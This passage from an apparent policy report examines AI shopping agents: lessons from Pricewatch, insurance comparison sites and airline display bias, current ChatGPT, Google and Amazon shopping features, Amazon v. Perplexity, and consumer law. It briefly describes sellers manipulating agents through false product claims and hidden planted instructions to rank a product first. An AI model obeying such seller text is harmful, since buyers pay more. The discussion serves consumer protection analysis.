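|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | −0.7% | −2.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Medium quality | 17.3% | 15.6% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| High quality | 27.3% | 26.9% | 24.3% | 24.9% |
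| All modules | 7.7% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 15.8% |
| Expected from price sensitivity alone | 4.2% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Buyers who wanted the cheapest module and refused every upgrade paid about what it cost to supply. The firm profited from everyone else, though its overall margin was only about $5–10 on a 128 MB module.

The list could also pass savings on to buyers quickly. In July 2000, one retailer apparently found an unusually cheap supplier of 256 MB modules and cut its price the same day to $218, $51 below the next-cheapest shop. The firm in the study was paying $270 wholesale. That autumn, when perhaps six shops had access to the cheap supply, the firm's low-quality modules sold for about $10 above cost. Low prices evidently depended on many rivals as well as a sorted list.

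Overall margins were still roughly two to three times what such price-sensitive customers would normally allow. Ellison and Ellison argue that this is because a price cut mostly attracts bargain hunters, who don't buy upgrades. When one of the firm's shops was first on a list for 256 MB modules, 63% of the modules it sold were low quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth. Reaching the top brought many more customers but less profit from each, so shops had less reason to undercut each other. When they included this effect, their predicted margins were within two percentage points of the real ones in three of the four categories.

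The study had no matching figures for shops outside Pricewatch, so it doesn't show how much buyers saved by using the list.

### Whether comparison sites stripped insurance policies

Insurance is a harder test, because a buyer may not discover what a policy leaves out until they make a claim. In the UK, comparison sites have become a main way to buy car and home insurance. Critics say insurers cut cover to lower their prices and rank higher in the results, a practice they call "hollowing out". Which?'s *Regulation of the consumer insurance market* reports that insurance brokers complained about this to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a decade ago. Brokers compete with the sites, so they had an interest in how the CMA responded.

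The CMA's *Digital comparison tools market study* (2017) investigated hollowing out and found the conditions for it. About half of users across the sectors surveyed looked at no more than three offers, and 41% of recent users had neither sorted nor filtered the results. On two sites that sold home insurance, 65% and 76% of users bought from one of the top five suppliers listed.

The CMA didn't find that hollowing out had generally happened. Some insurers told it that the focus on price had made it harder to offer high-quality products, but provided no evidence. The CMA asked seven insurers about claims that ended without any payment, which should be more common if people were buying unsuitable policies. These made up about the same share of claims whether customers had used a comparison site or bought directly. Defaqto, which gives policies star ratings, reported that more products were earning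 four or five stars.

The claims data is the best evidence against hollowing out, but it would show no difference between the two groups of customers if an insurer cut the cover in all its policies, wherever it sold them.

The CMA was more concerned about excesses, the part of a claim that policyholders pay themselves. Customers chose higher voluntary excesses on comparison sites than when buying directly. One site set the voluntary excess to £250 by default. The CMA couldn't tell whether such defaults caused the difference or the sites attracted people who cared more about price. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, to look into it.

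Quality ratings were meant to give buyers something to compare besides price. When a site displayed the ratings, policies with three stars got more clicks and policies with two stars got fewer. But one insurer told the CMA that suppliers designed their cover to earn a particular score and might cut features that didn't count toward it. Sellers can end up competing on a rating as they do on price, while neglecting what it doesn't measure.

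Regulators also changed what the sites had to tell buyers. The FCA's *Price comparison websites in the general insurance sector* (2014) describes rules that require sites to provide appropriate information on cover, benefits and exclusions. The FCA reviewed 14 sites that year and found that they weren't doing this properly, according to IBTimes UK's *FCA Warning*. The FCA later required insurers and comparison sites to sell add-ons only when a customer opted in, which rules out pre-ticked boxes.

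Newer evidence is mixed. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) studied FCA rules from 2022 that stopped insurers charging renewing customers more than new ones. The rules could have pushed insurers to cut quality in the same way, though they weren't about comparison sites.

| Measure of quality | Change after the 2022 rules |
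|---|---|
| Seven common features in home policies and seven in car policies, such as legal cover | No significant change |
| Maximum payout on home policies | Higher for most customers |
| Compulsory excess on car insurance | Higher, so customers pay more of each claim |
| Number of "essentials" car policies, with basic cover | Almost tripled, according to the comparison site Go.Compare |

Chan and colleagues called the overall result inconclusive. They acknowledged that their sample might have missed the growth in basic policies, because a quarter of the sampled insurers sold none up to 2024.

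The consumer group Fairer Finance found it "strange" that the FCA had distanced itself from the idea that its rules had sped up hollowing out. The group's managing director, James Daley, repeated the warning to a House of Lords committee in June 2026, as Simons (2026) reported in *‘Hollowing out’ of PMI and protection plans as comparison sites dominate*. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Daley said that an insurer has to be among the top five brands to sell on a comparison site, and that insurers had cut cover and raised excesses and charges to stay in the top five. But he also said that price competition had been great for consumers in many ways.

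A driver who is short of money may be glad of a basic policy, and selling one isn't necessarily deceptive. Buyers are deceived when they believe the policy includes cover that it lacks, and counting the features in policies can't show how often that happens.

### The airlines that owned the list

Airline reservation systems show what can happen when a seller also controls the ranking. In the 1980s and 1990s, American travel agents typed two cities into a computer reservations system, which listed the flights between them. Airlines owned these systems. The parent company of American Airlines owned Sabre, the largest, and United was one of the main owners of Apollo, the second largest. Travel agencies sold about 70% of US airline tickets, according to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997), and each office usually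 relied on one system.

A reservation system screen held about seven lines of flight information, and travel agents were most likely to book the first flight listed. That flight was often the most suitable, but the airlines had long known that position itself brought bookings. Before regulation, every airline-owned system favoured its owner's flights. This practice, called display bias, works even when every time and fare on the screen is correct.

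In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned airline reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. The ban covered only each system's main display, so some operators created biased secondary displays. The Department of Transportation, which took over from the Board, later persuaded operators to stop offering these displays, and formally banned them in 1992.

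Airlines could also choose ranking criteria that looked neutral but favored their own flights. American once asked regulators to make other systems rely less on total journey time, and its internal documents showed that ranking by journey time tended to place its flights lower. Apollo gave heavy weight to how closely a flight matched the requested departure time. Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express complained that this ranked their one-stop flights below less convenient connections, which benefited Apollo's owners.

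Frontier Airlines had a similar complaint about Denver, where its jets competed with a commuter airline that flew propeller planes and sold seats under United's code. Apollo ranked connections within one airline higher, and it counted the commuter flights as United's. A connection from Frontier to United therefore appeared lower on the screen than one from the commuter airline to United.

New rules in 1997 addressed both complaints. Each system had to offer at least one display that didn't automatically favour connections within one airline. Every display had to give significant weight to journey time or favour flights without a change of plane. The Department put off a broader rule requiring displays to reflect what travellers want. It had earlier doubted that there was a single best way to list flights, and without one, a ban on bad rankings is hard to write.

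Code-sharing agreements gave airlines another way to fill the screen. Under these agreements, several airlines sell seats on the same flight, each using its own code, so one flight can appear several times. If three airlines shared two flights, the listings could take up six of the screen's seven lines. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations; Statements of General Policy* (2002) calls excessive listings of this kind "screen padding."

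European rules limited each service to two codes. In *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), the Department of Transportation declined to set a limit in the US, partly because Sabre and another system, Amadeus, had already adopted the European limit. The Department expected other systems to follow if duplicates annoyed travel agencies, which could now switch systems more easily.

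The same document ended the US rules. By then the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling more tickets through their own websites. Most of the rules expired on 31 January 2004 and the ban on display bias on 31 July. The Department kept the ban longer because it thought systems might well bias their displays if the ban ended at once. It recognised that a system without an airline owner could still sell better display positions.

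Regulation partly returned when the Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections* (2016) prohibited airlines and ticket agents from favouring particular airlines in electronic displays unless they disclose the bias. The current federal regulation (eCFR) requires a clear notice at the top of each set of results.

### What an AI agent could do differently

Many of these tactics worked because people had little time to check. Ellison and Ellison note that nobody could ask a search engine for a "decent-quality memory module sold with reasonable shipping, return, warranty, and other terms". A buyer can ask an AI agent for that. The agent could add the delivery charge to each price and read every returns policy, and the $1 module would lose its advantage. But the agent depends on shops to supply the data, and OpenAI's product feed makes both shipping and returns information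 optional.

Agents could also penalize sellers for leaving a field blank. Gabaix and Laibson point out that if all buyers assumed hidden prices were high, sellers would reveal them. People rarely think this way, but a developer could program an agent to do it every time. If agents counted a missing shipping price as $15, a shop that charged $5 would have a good reason to list it. This rule would also penalize an honest shop with poor software until it filled in the field.

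Reading more fields is less useful for judging quality. A seller's description wouldn't have shown how often a cheap memory module failed, and a list of features doesn't show how an insurer handles claims.

Sellers would also learn which fields influence agents' choices. The agents in ACES responded strongly to small differences in ratings, which gives shops the same incentive to seek higher ratings that insurers had to seek higher star ratings. Buyers who state their own requirements make it harder to target particular fields, because a seller can't know in advance which field will decide the sale.

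A listing's position should matter less to a program that can sort a thousand flights at once and merge duplicates, provided each record names the airline that operates the flight. But tools that can re-sort a list aren't always used to do so. US rules allowed travel agencies to build better displays with outside software, and few did. AI agents can also leave such options unused. In a large simulated store, GPT-5.6 Sol never looked past the first page of results.

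Sorting the results can't recover a flight that the reservation system left out. Before 1992, some systems limited how many connecting airports rival airlines could nominate, so some of those airlines' routes might never have appeared. A travel agency that used only one system was unlikely to notice. An AI agent can query several services and compare their answers, which would expose such gaps unless all the services draw on the same list.

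## AI shopping services in operation: ranking, paid placement and access

The operators of ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant now decide which products and sellers many shoppers see, in what order, and whether a seller can pay for a better position. Pricewatch and the airline reservation systems once played a similar role. The operators have announced many new features since September 2025, but they have published far less about what people buy, and outsiders have hardly begun to check the recommendations.

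### How ChatGPT picks products and shops

ChatGPT first selects products that look relevant to a request. When the user opens one, it ranks the merchants that sell it. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page for users, explains roughly how both steps work.

ChatGPT chooses products using structured data such as prices and descriptions, other third-party material, and the answer the model would give before searching. It may also use stored information about the user. If a buyer mentions a $30 budget, price counts for more. ChatGPT ranks merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant makes the product or is its primary seller.

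Neither list includes payment or the use of a particular checkout, and OpenAI states that product results are not ads, which it keeps separate. But the phrase "factors like" allows for other factors, and the page gives no weights. In what seems to be an earlier version of the page, OpenAI also promised that partnerships did not influence the results, but the current version omits this. Buyers have lost a clear commitment that they could have held the company to, although the omission doesn't show that partners now rank higher.

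The way ChatGPT ranks merchants has changed before. In 2025, PPC Land reported that ChatGPT did not rank them by price or shipping terms, and that the outside companies supplying the product data mostly determined the order. A shopper who assumed that the first shop listed was the cheapest could easily have been wrong.

The first shop still matters because ChatGPT's initial answer usually shows its price, which OpenAI warns may not be the lowest. When several merchants sell the product, the cheapest offer ChatGPT has data on may get a "Best price" label. OpenAI tells buyers to confirm the final price with the merchant, including taxes, fees and shipping. The shop selling headphones for $79 plus a $6.50 handling fee might therefore get the label over a rival charging $82 in total. Pricewatch stopped a similar trick only when it began sorting by total price.

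ChatGPT also writes labels, such as "Budget-friendly" and "Most popular", which OpenAI says are neither guaranteed nor verified. "Budget-friendly" might mean only that reviewers often mention good value. The shopping agents in ACES gave great weight to an unexplained "Overall Pick" badge, and people may do the same with a label that appears to be ChatGPT's own judgement. If a seller describes a product as a bestseller, the model could plausibly turn that claim into a label.

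Something similar could happen when ChatGPT simplifies titles and descriptions. It might remove "Studio-grade sound that professionals trust", which would help the buyer, but it would probably repeat the claim of 40 hours on one charge in its own words. ChatGPT draws its review summaries from public websites, so a seller can't control them just by editing its feed. But OpenAI doesn't verify the reviews, so a seller could still pay for fake ones on those sites.

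Some errors result from delays rather than dishonesty. OpenAI acknowledges that new prices and shipping terms may take time to appear. It recommends in its developer guide that merchants send a full feed once a day, with updates in between. A shop that skips the updates could advertise an outdated price until its next full upload.

Marketers are already teaching sellers how to use the feed. Search Engine Land's *Optimizing for ChatGPT Shopping*, a guide to an earlier version of the feed, advised merchants to use the full length of titles and descriptions because "every character is another chance" to match a shopper's wording. It also told them to report genuine sales in the popularity field, but noted the risk that sellers would inflate it. The guide separated what OpenAI had confirmed about ranking from its own guesses, which included the influence of reviews.

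### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google introduced shopping ads in AI Mode on 11 February 2026, according to PPC Land. It had already launched Direct Offers, another commercial feature, on the same day as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Shoppers in AI Mode may therefore see products that sellers paid to promote, and an agent reading the results would need a label in the data to identify them.

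To sell through Google's checkout, a merchant needs an account with Merchant Center, the service that already handles product feeds for Google. According to PPC Land, a merchant's products qualify if the feed is complete, its prices match the shop's and its returns policy is accurate. This gives merchants a better incentive to supply good data than OpenAI's optional fields do, because a merchant with poor data loses sales. Qualifying for checkout is separate from ranking well, but it can have a similar effect, because a buyer who wants to pay without leaving Google can't buy from a cheaper shop that hasn't qualified.

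Microsoft launched Copilot Checkout on 8 January 2026 with PayPal, Shopify and Stripe, so people can now buy products through Copilot. The launch doesn't show how Copilot ranks products or whether it ranks merchants higher if they accept its checkout.

Amazon has made its shopping assistant more prominent. Shoppers had to click an icon to use Rufus, its earlier chatbot. In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which answers some queries typed into the ordinary search bar and appears by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon also has an experimental agent, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases from other retailers within Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*.

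Amazon runs both the shop and the assistant, and sells advertising to the merchants who compete for a place in the results. The airlines that owned reservation systems had the same conflict of interest and used those systems to favour their own flights. That history is a good reason to examine Amazon's assistant, though it isn't evidence that the assistant is biased.

### What happened to Instant Checkout

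OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let users buy products without leaving ChatGPT. TechInformed reported that Americans on the free, Plus and Pro plans could buy from US Etsy sellers, and that Shopify merchants and multi-item carts would follow. Walmart also signed up, according to Retail Insight Network. OpenAI and Stripe had designed the payment token in the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for this kind of purchase.

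Six months later, OpenAI changed direction. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 24 March, it admitted that the first version wasn't flexible enough and said it was letting merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. At the time, its documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. By November, EconoTimes described the project as over in *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

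According to PPC Land, Walmart reported that Instant Checkout converted three times worse than links to Walmart's own site, which presumably means that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy. The comparison doesn't show why. People may have disliked paying inside a chatbot, or those who clicked through to Walmart may already have been keener to buy. A low conversion rate isn't necessarily bad for buyers, since they might have regretted some of the purchases they didn't make.

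Walmart now has an app inside ChatGPT with its own payments and loyalty scheme. Shopify merchants complete sales on their own online stores, which open in a browser within ChatGPT. The feeds remain in use. By March, Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had connected to ACP for product discovery.

ChatGPT still uses structured data for choosing products but has mostly returned payment to pages and apps that merchants design. This is nearly the opposite of what would best protect buyers from deception. Structured data helps most at checkout and much less while the buyer is choosing, when false ratings, invented claims and ranking matter.

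OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) announces a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check on every purchase. It is launching first for US Pro subscribers, through an OpenAI product called dots. Businesses can accept the payments with their existing systems, so a shop doesn't need an API for agents. But an agent using the shop's ordinary checkout can still encounter a pre-ticked protection plan, and the buyer has to notice the $12.99 charge before approving the purchase.

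OpenAI is also bringing sellers into the conversation through its new Business Agents, which answer questions for eligible US online shops and services, according to EconoTimes. A shopper who doubts the battery claim could perhaps ask the seller's agent about it. That would clear up the confusion if the seller is honest, but a dishonest seller could tailor its sales talk to the shopper's question, which it can't do with a fixed description.

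### Announcements and measured use

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has prominent supporters but little visible uptake outside Google. More than 20 companies endorsed it at launch, and Target and Walmart switched on checkout in Gemini and AI Mode the same day. In March, *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026) announced that Salesforce, Stripe and the platform company Commerce would soon add the protocol to their software. In April, five companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, joined its technical council. In May, Google extended the protocol to hotels, food delivery and three more countries.

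That same month, Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites and found 26 with a detectable UCP file, PPC Land reports. None belonged to the companies that had developed or endorsed the protocol. The scan far undercounts participating shops because it misses merchants connected through Google, which doesn't require them to host anything themselves. But it suggests that very few merchants had published a file for other companies' agents to discover. UCP's designers wanted any agent to be able to find any merchant, but most merchants will deal with the protocol only through Google's requirements.

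Several other figures sound like measures of AI shopping and measure something else.

| Published figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion people a week use ChatGPT | Use for any purpose | How many shop or buy |
| 75 million people a day use AI Mode | Use for any purpose, from research Google commissioned | How many shop or buy |
| "Millions" of Shopify merchants are open in ChatGPT | Shops whose products can appear | How many have made a sale |
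| Instant Checkout converted three times worse than links | Walmart's shoppers | What happened at other retailers |
| Agents make under 1% of visits to major retailers | Traffic to shops' sites | Choices people made before visiting a shop |

Shopify's figure may count merchants as open for business in ChatGPT even if they never decided to sell there. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) quotes an email in which Shopify told merchants that the ChatGPT channel would "launch by default" for their stores.

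The figure of under 1% comes from AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers, a trade newsletter, and is only a rough guide. The newsletter also cites Adobe data in which visitors arriving from AI assistants were about 40% more likely to buy. The assistant may not have caused the difference because, as the newsletter points out, people who consult one may already be more determined to buy.

### What outsiders have checked

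Independent audits of these services are scarce. The closest thing to one is a price comparison by Productrise, which tracked more than 2 million listings from 9 to 31 August 2026. PPC Land reports that identical products appeared 21.6% more expensive in Google's AI Mode than in standard Google search on the same day. The leading seller differed for 49.6% of the products Productrise matched between the two services.

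Lindsay Owens, a critic of Google's plans, warned in January that combining search history, conversations and retailers' records could let sellers set a price for each person. Google replied that merchants can't show prices above those on their own sites. Productrise compared the offers the two services display, not the prices different people pay, so its result doesn't settle that argument. If AI Mode tended to select more expensive shops, buyers would pay more even if every price matched the shop's own page.

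AI Mode might have good reasons for preferring the merchants it chose, such as faster delivery or a better returns policy. It might also be choosing from a narrower set of merchants, or giving weight to something that doesn't help the buyer. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. But it suggests that two services run by the same company can send a buyer to different shops for the same product, so checking that each record is accurate isn't enough.

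Evidence on other kinds of error is thinner still. A useful audit would put the same requests to each service many times, record which sellers and labels appeared, and check the final total at the shop for each recommendation. That would show how often "Best price" was the lowest price, how often the feed disagreed with the shop, and whether a few merchants received most of the recommendations. Experiments such as ACES can't answer these questions because the researchers built the shops and chose the product order.

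### Amazon v. Perplexity

Any such audit would require access to shops' pages, as would an agent checking a feed for itself. Amazon has spent more than a year trying to control access to its own. By November 2025 it had used its robots.txt file to tell several AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Modern Retail (2025) reported that the latest additions included the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information for users. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that these instructions aren't legally binding.

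That month, Amazon also sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not welcome. Comet didn't send the identifying signal that would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking federal and California laws against hacking.

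On 9 March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). An appeals court paused the order eight days later and cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who had entered Amazon's computers. Judge Milan Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that the Comet browser runs on the customer's machine and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't choose what to do next, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the agent.

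The judges decided that the customer accessed Amazon, using the agent as a tool. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law might make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping the agent get in. They limited the decision to this law and the facts before them, and left open whether a company with more control over its agent might be liable. A court could therefore rule differently on an agent that runs on the AI company's own servers.

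Amazon also argued that Comet might harm shoppers by failing to choose the best price, delivery method or product. The court found the evidence for this weak. It was also unsure how much customers would blame the agent for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it.

In August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August opinion had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon tried that. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint, filed on 21 September, that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The ruling applies only to the facts the judges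 had before them, so the accusation could weaken it if the disputed statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon.

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its online store. Customers who sent Muse there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the terms "to which our customers have agreed".

### Who may decide what an agent sees

Amazon's case for control is most convincing when it argues that agents should operate openly. The company compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept that some don't want to take part. A shop that can't tell an agent from a person may find it harder to spot a stolen account or trace a faulty order. Amazon accuses Muse of scraping account data and apparently storing customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

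Perplexity replies that an agent has the permissions of the person using it, so if a customer may read a page and press a button, software working for that customer may do the same. Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that the company also argues Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Perplexity has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Amazon does earn money from advertising that an agent could skip. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which a buyer who wants the cheapest suitable product may consider an advantage.

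A shop that can recognise an AI agent can block it, or in principle show it a different order of results or a higher price. An agent can protect its buyer from this by hiding that it is an agent, but hiding makes honest agents look like suspicious ones. Agents would have less reason to hide if shops had to offer them the same prices and terms as people.

If a shop can exclude browsing agents through its terms, the agents will need an API or feed that the shop approves, and the shop will choose what goes into it. Amazon doesn't seem opposed to structured access, since it sits on the Universal Commerce Protocol's technical council. But a shop that controls agents' only access to its data could leave out the "Sponsored" label or the cheapest seller, and agents couldn't check the data against a page, as search engines did to catch false product markup.

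If agents may use the pages, they can still make that check, but they are also exposed to the ticked boxes and countdowns. An agent could reduce this exposure by searching the feed and opening the page only to confirm the claims that decided its choice. The court's decision does not rule this out, at least for a browser on the customer's own machine, but the contract claim could still prevent it.

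Giving agents access to shops' pages wouldn't put buyers fully in control either, because the companies that run the agents also decide what to show. France's competition authority has warned that customers could become locked in to a few of these companies, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic holding 84% of AI agents, PPC Land reports. When a large shop blocks these companies, their comparisons leave out its offers. ChatGPT can give its "Best price" label only to an offer it has data on, so a buyer who sees the label on a $79 pair of headphones may never learn that Amazon sells them for $70, unless ChatGPT mentions which shops it couldn't check.

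## Consumer law and checks on merchant data

A shop breaks consumer law in the EU, the UK and the US if its web page advertises 40 hours of battery life for headphones that last 20 hours. The same claim is just as false in a product feed, but lawmakers wrote most of these rules for a person looking at a screen, and some may not apply when a program reads the offer. The rules also can't deter sellers unless somebody notices the false claim, so it matters whether a false record is easier to catch than a manipulative page.

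### Who has to be misled

The EU's main law on misleading sales practices is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It bans misleading claims and omissions before, during and after a sale, and applies to any trader targeting EU consumers, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A claim is normally unlawful if it would probably lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Courts assume this consumer is "reasonably well-informed, reasonably observant and circumspect", though the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that they can have cognitive biases.

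In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and would matter to their choice. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 uses a similar test. A regulator generally doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so a merchant whose software marks every item "in stock" can't defend a false listing by saying it never checked.

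| Rule | What it covers | Whom or what it refers to | Does it cover a record sent through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on misleading practices | False or missing information about price, stock or features | The average consumer | Yes if the claim reaches the buyer, less clearly if only the agent reads it |
| EU list of practices banned outright | Fake reviews, false deadlines, undisclosed paid ranking | Mostly the trader's conduct | Probably, though the ranking rule mentions a consumer's search |
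| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deceptive design by online platforms | An "online interface" and its users | Possibly, but only for platforms |
| UK 2024 Act | Misleading practices, hidden fees, fake reviews | Mostly the average consumer | Much as under the EU ban |
| US ban on deception | Claims and omissions likely to mislead | A consumer acting reasonably | Yes if the claim reaches the buyer, otherwise open to argument |

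The last column is an interpretation. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, a law firm's guide to the UK rules, calls the answers "uncertain and untested".

If an agent recommends the headphones and repeats the 40-hour figure, the seller has misled the buyer in the ordinary way, through the agent. The case is harder when the agent buys without explaining its choice. In the attacks by Louck and colleagues, a false claim that one product had replaced another led agents to choose the more expensive one. A buyer who never heard that claim had no false belief about it, and the seller could argue that the claim reached no consumer. A regulator could reply that the agent was acting for a consumer, who paid too much as a result. The regulator seems to have the better argument, since a seller who lied to a human assistant would hardly escape liability because the assistant's employer never heard the lie.

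Consumer law has a more serious gap when text affects only software. An average consumer who read a planted instruction to rank one product first would probably find it odd and carry on, so a test based on that person's reaction might show no harm. CMS raises the possibility of practices that trick consumers' agents without consumers seeing them, but doesn't settle whether the 2024 Act would cover them. According to Busch's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but offers no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them.

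The opposite mismatch, where the law bans a tactic that doesn't work on agents, does less damage. Scarcity labels didn't help sellers with the agents in ACES, but the EU bans false claims that an offer will last only a very limited time, whether or not they influence anyone.

The law requires more of sellers on hidden fees than the feed formats do. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) reminds UK businesses that advertised prices should include all unavoidable charges. A UK shop that sells headphones for 79 plus a compulsory handling fee of 6.50 should therefore enter 85.50 in the price field. The lack of a separate fee field is a poor excuse for omitting the fee, because the price field can hold the total. In the US, the FTC's 2025 rule on hidden fees covers only event tickets and short-term lodging, so a headphone shop would be subject only to the general ban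 on deception.

### Interfaces and paid ranking

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms, such as marketplaces, from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. The Act defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and apps, so an API arguably counts. But a shop selling only its own goods isn't a platform, and Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the unfair-practices directive or EU data protection law already covers. A false rating in a marketplace's API would usually fall under the directive, which judges practices by their effect on the average consumer.

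The rules on ranking don't fit APIs well. EU law bans search results that don't clearly disclose payment for a higher position, but the wording refers to a consumer's own search query. An agent's query on the consumer's behalf ought to count, though a platform could dispute it. Services that let consumers search among several sellers must also explain the main factors that determine the order of results, in a section directly accessible from the results page. An API reply has no such page. The platform could put the explanation on its website, where a person might find it, but an agent using the API would not read it there.

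This leaves a gap between two companies. A shop or platform might send paid results through the Universal Commerce Protocol, whose standard search reply has no field for sponsorship. The AI service that shows those results to the buyer can't disclose a payment it doesn't know about, so each company could blame the other. A compulsory "sponsored" field would mostly solve this problem, and a regulator could check it much more easily than the size of a label on a page.

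UK guidance is stricter on the service that makes the comparison. In one CMA example, a business whose agent finds customers the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, what data it used, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers. A "Best price" label that covers only the shops in a feed would fit this advice poorly unless the buyer could also see which shops were missing. CMS considers it misleading for an agent's provider to hide that a seller paid for promotion, if this affects what the average consumer buys.

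### What regulators have said about agents

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the unfair-practices directive with a regulation that carries over its contents and applies directly in every member state. The directive remains the law for now. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the new rules would not apply until 12 months after they enter into force.

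Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on deceptive interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface, including our headphone shop. An annex would list designs that are always unlawful, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. In cross-border cases it handled itself, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 10 still protects "consumers", so it would probably remain unclear whether it covers a claim that only an agent reads. The Commission might use its power over the annex to ban designs aimed at agents, such as hidden instructions, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the scope of that power is likely to be disputed.

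*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the proposal also has rules on AI agents that act for people, and the headline of Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* mentions shopping agents. It is unclear whether these rules will be enough. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) listed protection in relation to AI agents among the questions that still needed careful study. Rules that make an agent's provider behave well would help buyers, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a merchant from lying to the agent.

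On 9 March 2026, the UK's CMA published its guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers, including through a comparison service or a shop's chatbot. A business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. It risks a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance barely covers what a shop owes to an agent acting for a buyer. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper published the same day, is more relevant to that question. It explains that what matters under UK law is the effect on consumers' decisions, whether people, algorithms or interface design produced it. This supports treating false information in a shop's product feed the same way as false information on its web page.

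US writers have had less official guidance to draw on. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) cites no federal guidance on shopping agents and points instead to existing laws on unfair practices and undisclosed endorsements. The FTC also has a rule against fake reviews, in force since October 2024, that allows it to seek civil penalties. A seller who buys reviews to raise the rating in a feed breaks the rule by buying them, whether a person or an AI agent later reads the rating.

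Some duties are hard to meet without a person at a screen. EU and UK law require buyers to acknowledge explicitly that placing an order means paying, usually with a button labelled something like "Buy now". The checkout protocols described earlier mostly keep a final screen for this. But a buyer who signs limits in advance and lets the agent purchase later never sees the button, and Busch considers it unresolved whether the agent can give the acknowledgement instead. More generally, Busch argues that complying with rules that assume a screen becomes "structurally impossible" when agents transact through APIs.

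Busch proposes writing the legal duties into the protocols, so that an order can't go through without the required information or consent. This would work well for missing fees and return terms, since software can reject an incomplete record, but it wouldn't catch false information in a complete one.

### Recalibrating the law, or making agents loyal

Consumer lawyers generally expect agents to cope better than people with some kinds of manipulation. The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher write in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, that agents can avoid biases that mislead human shoppers and can read terms of service that no person would read. The experiments on shop pages only partly support this, since agents mostly ignored oversized buttons but did worse than people with pre-ticked boxes.

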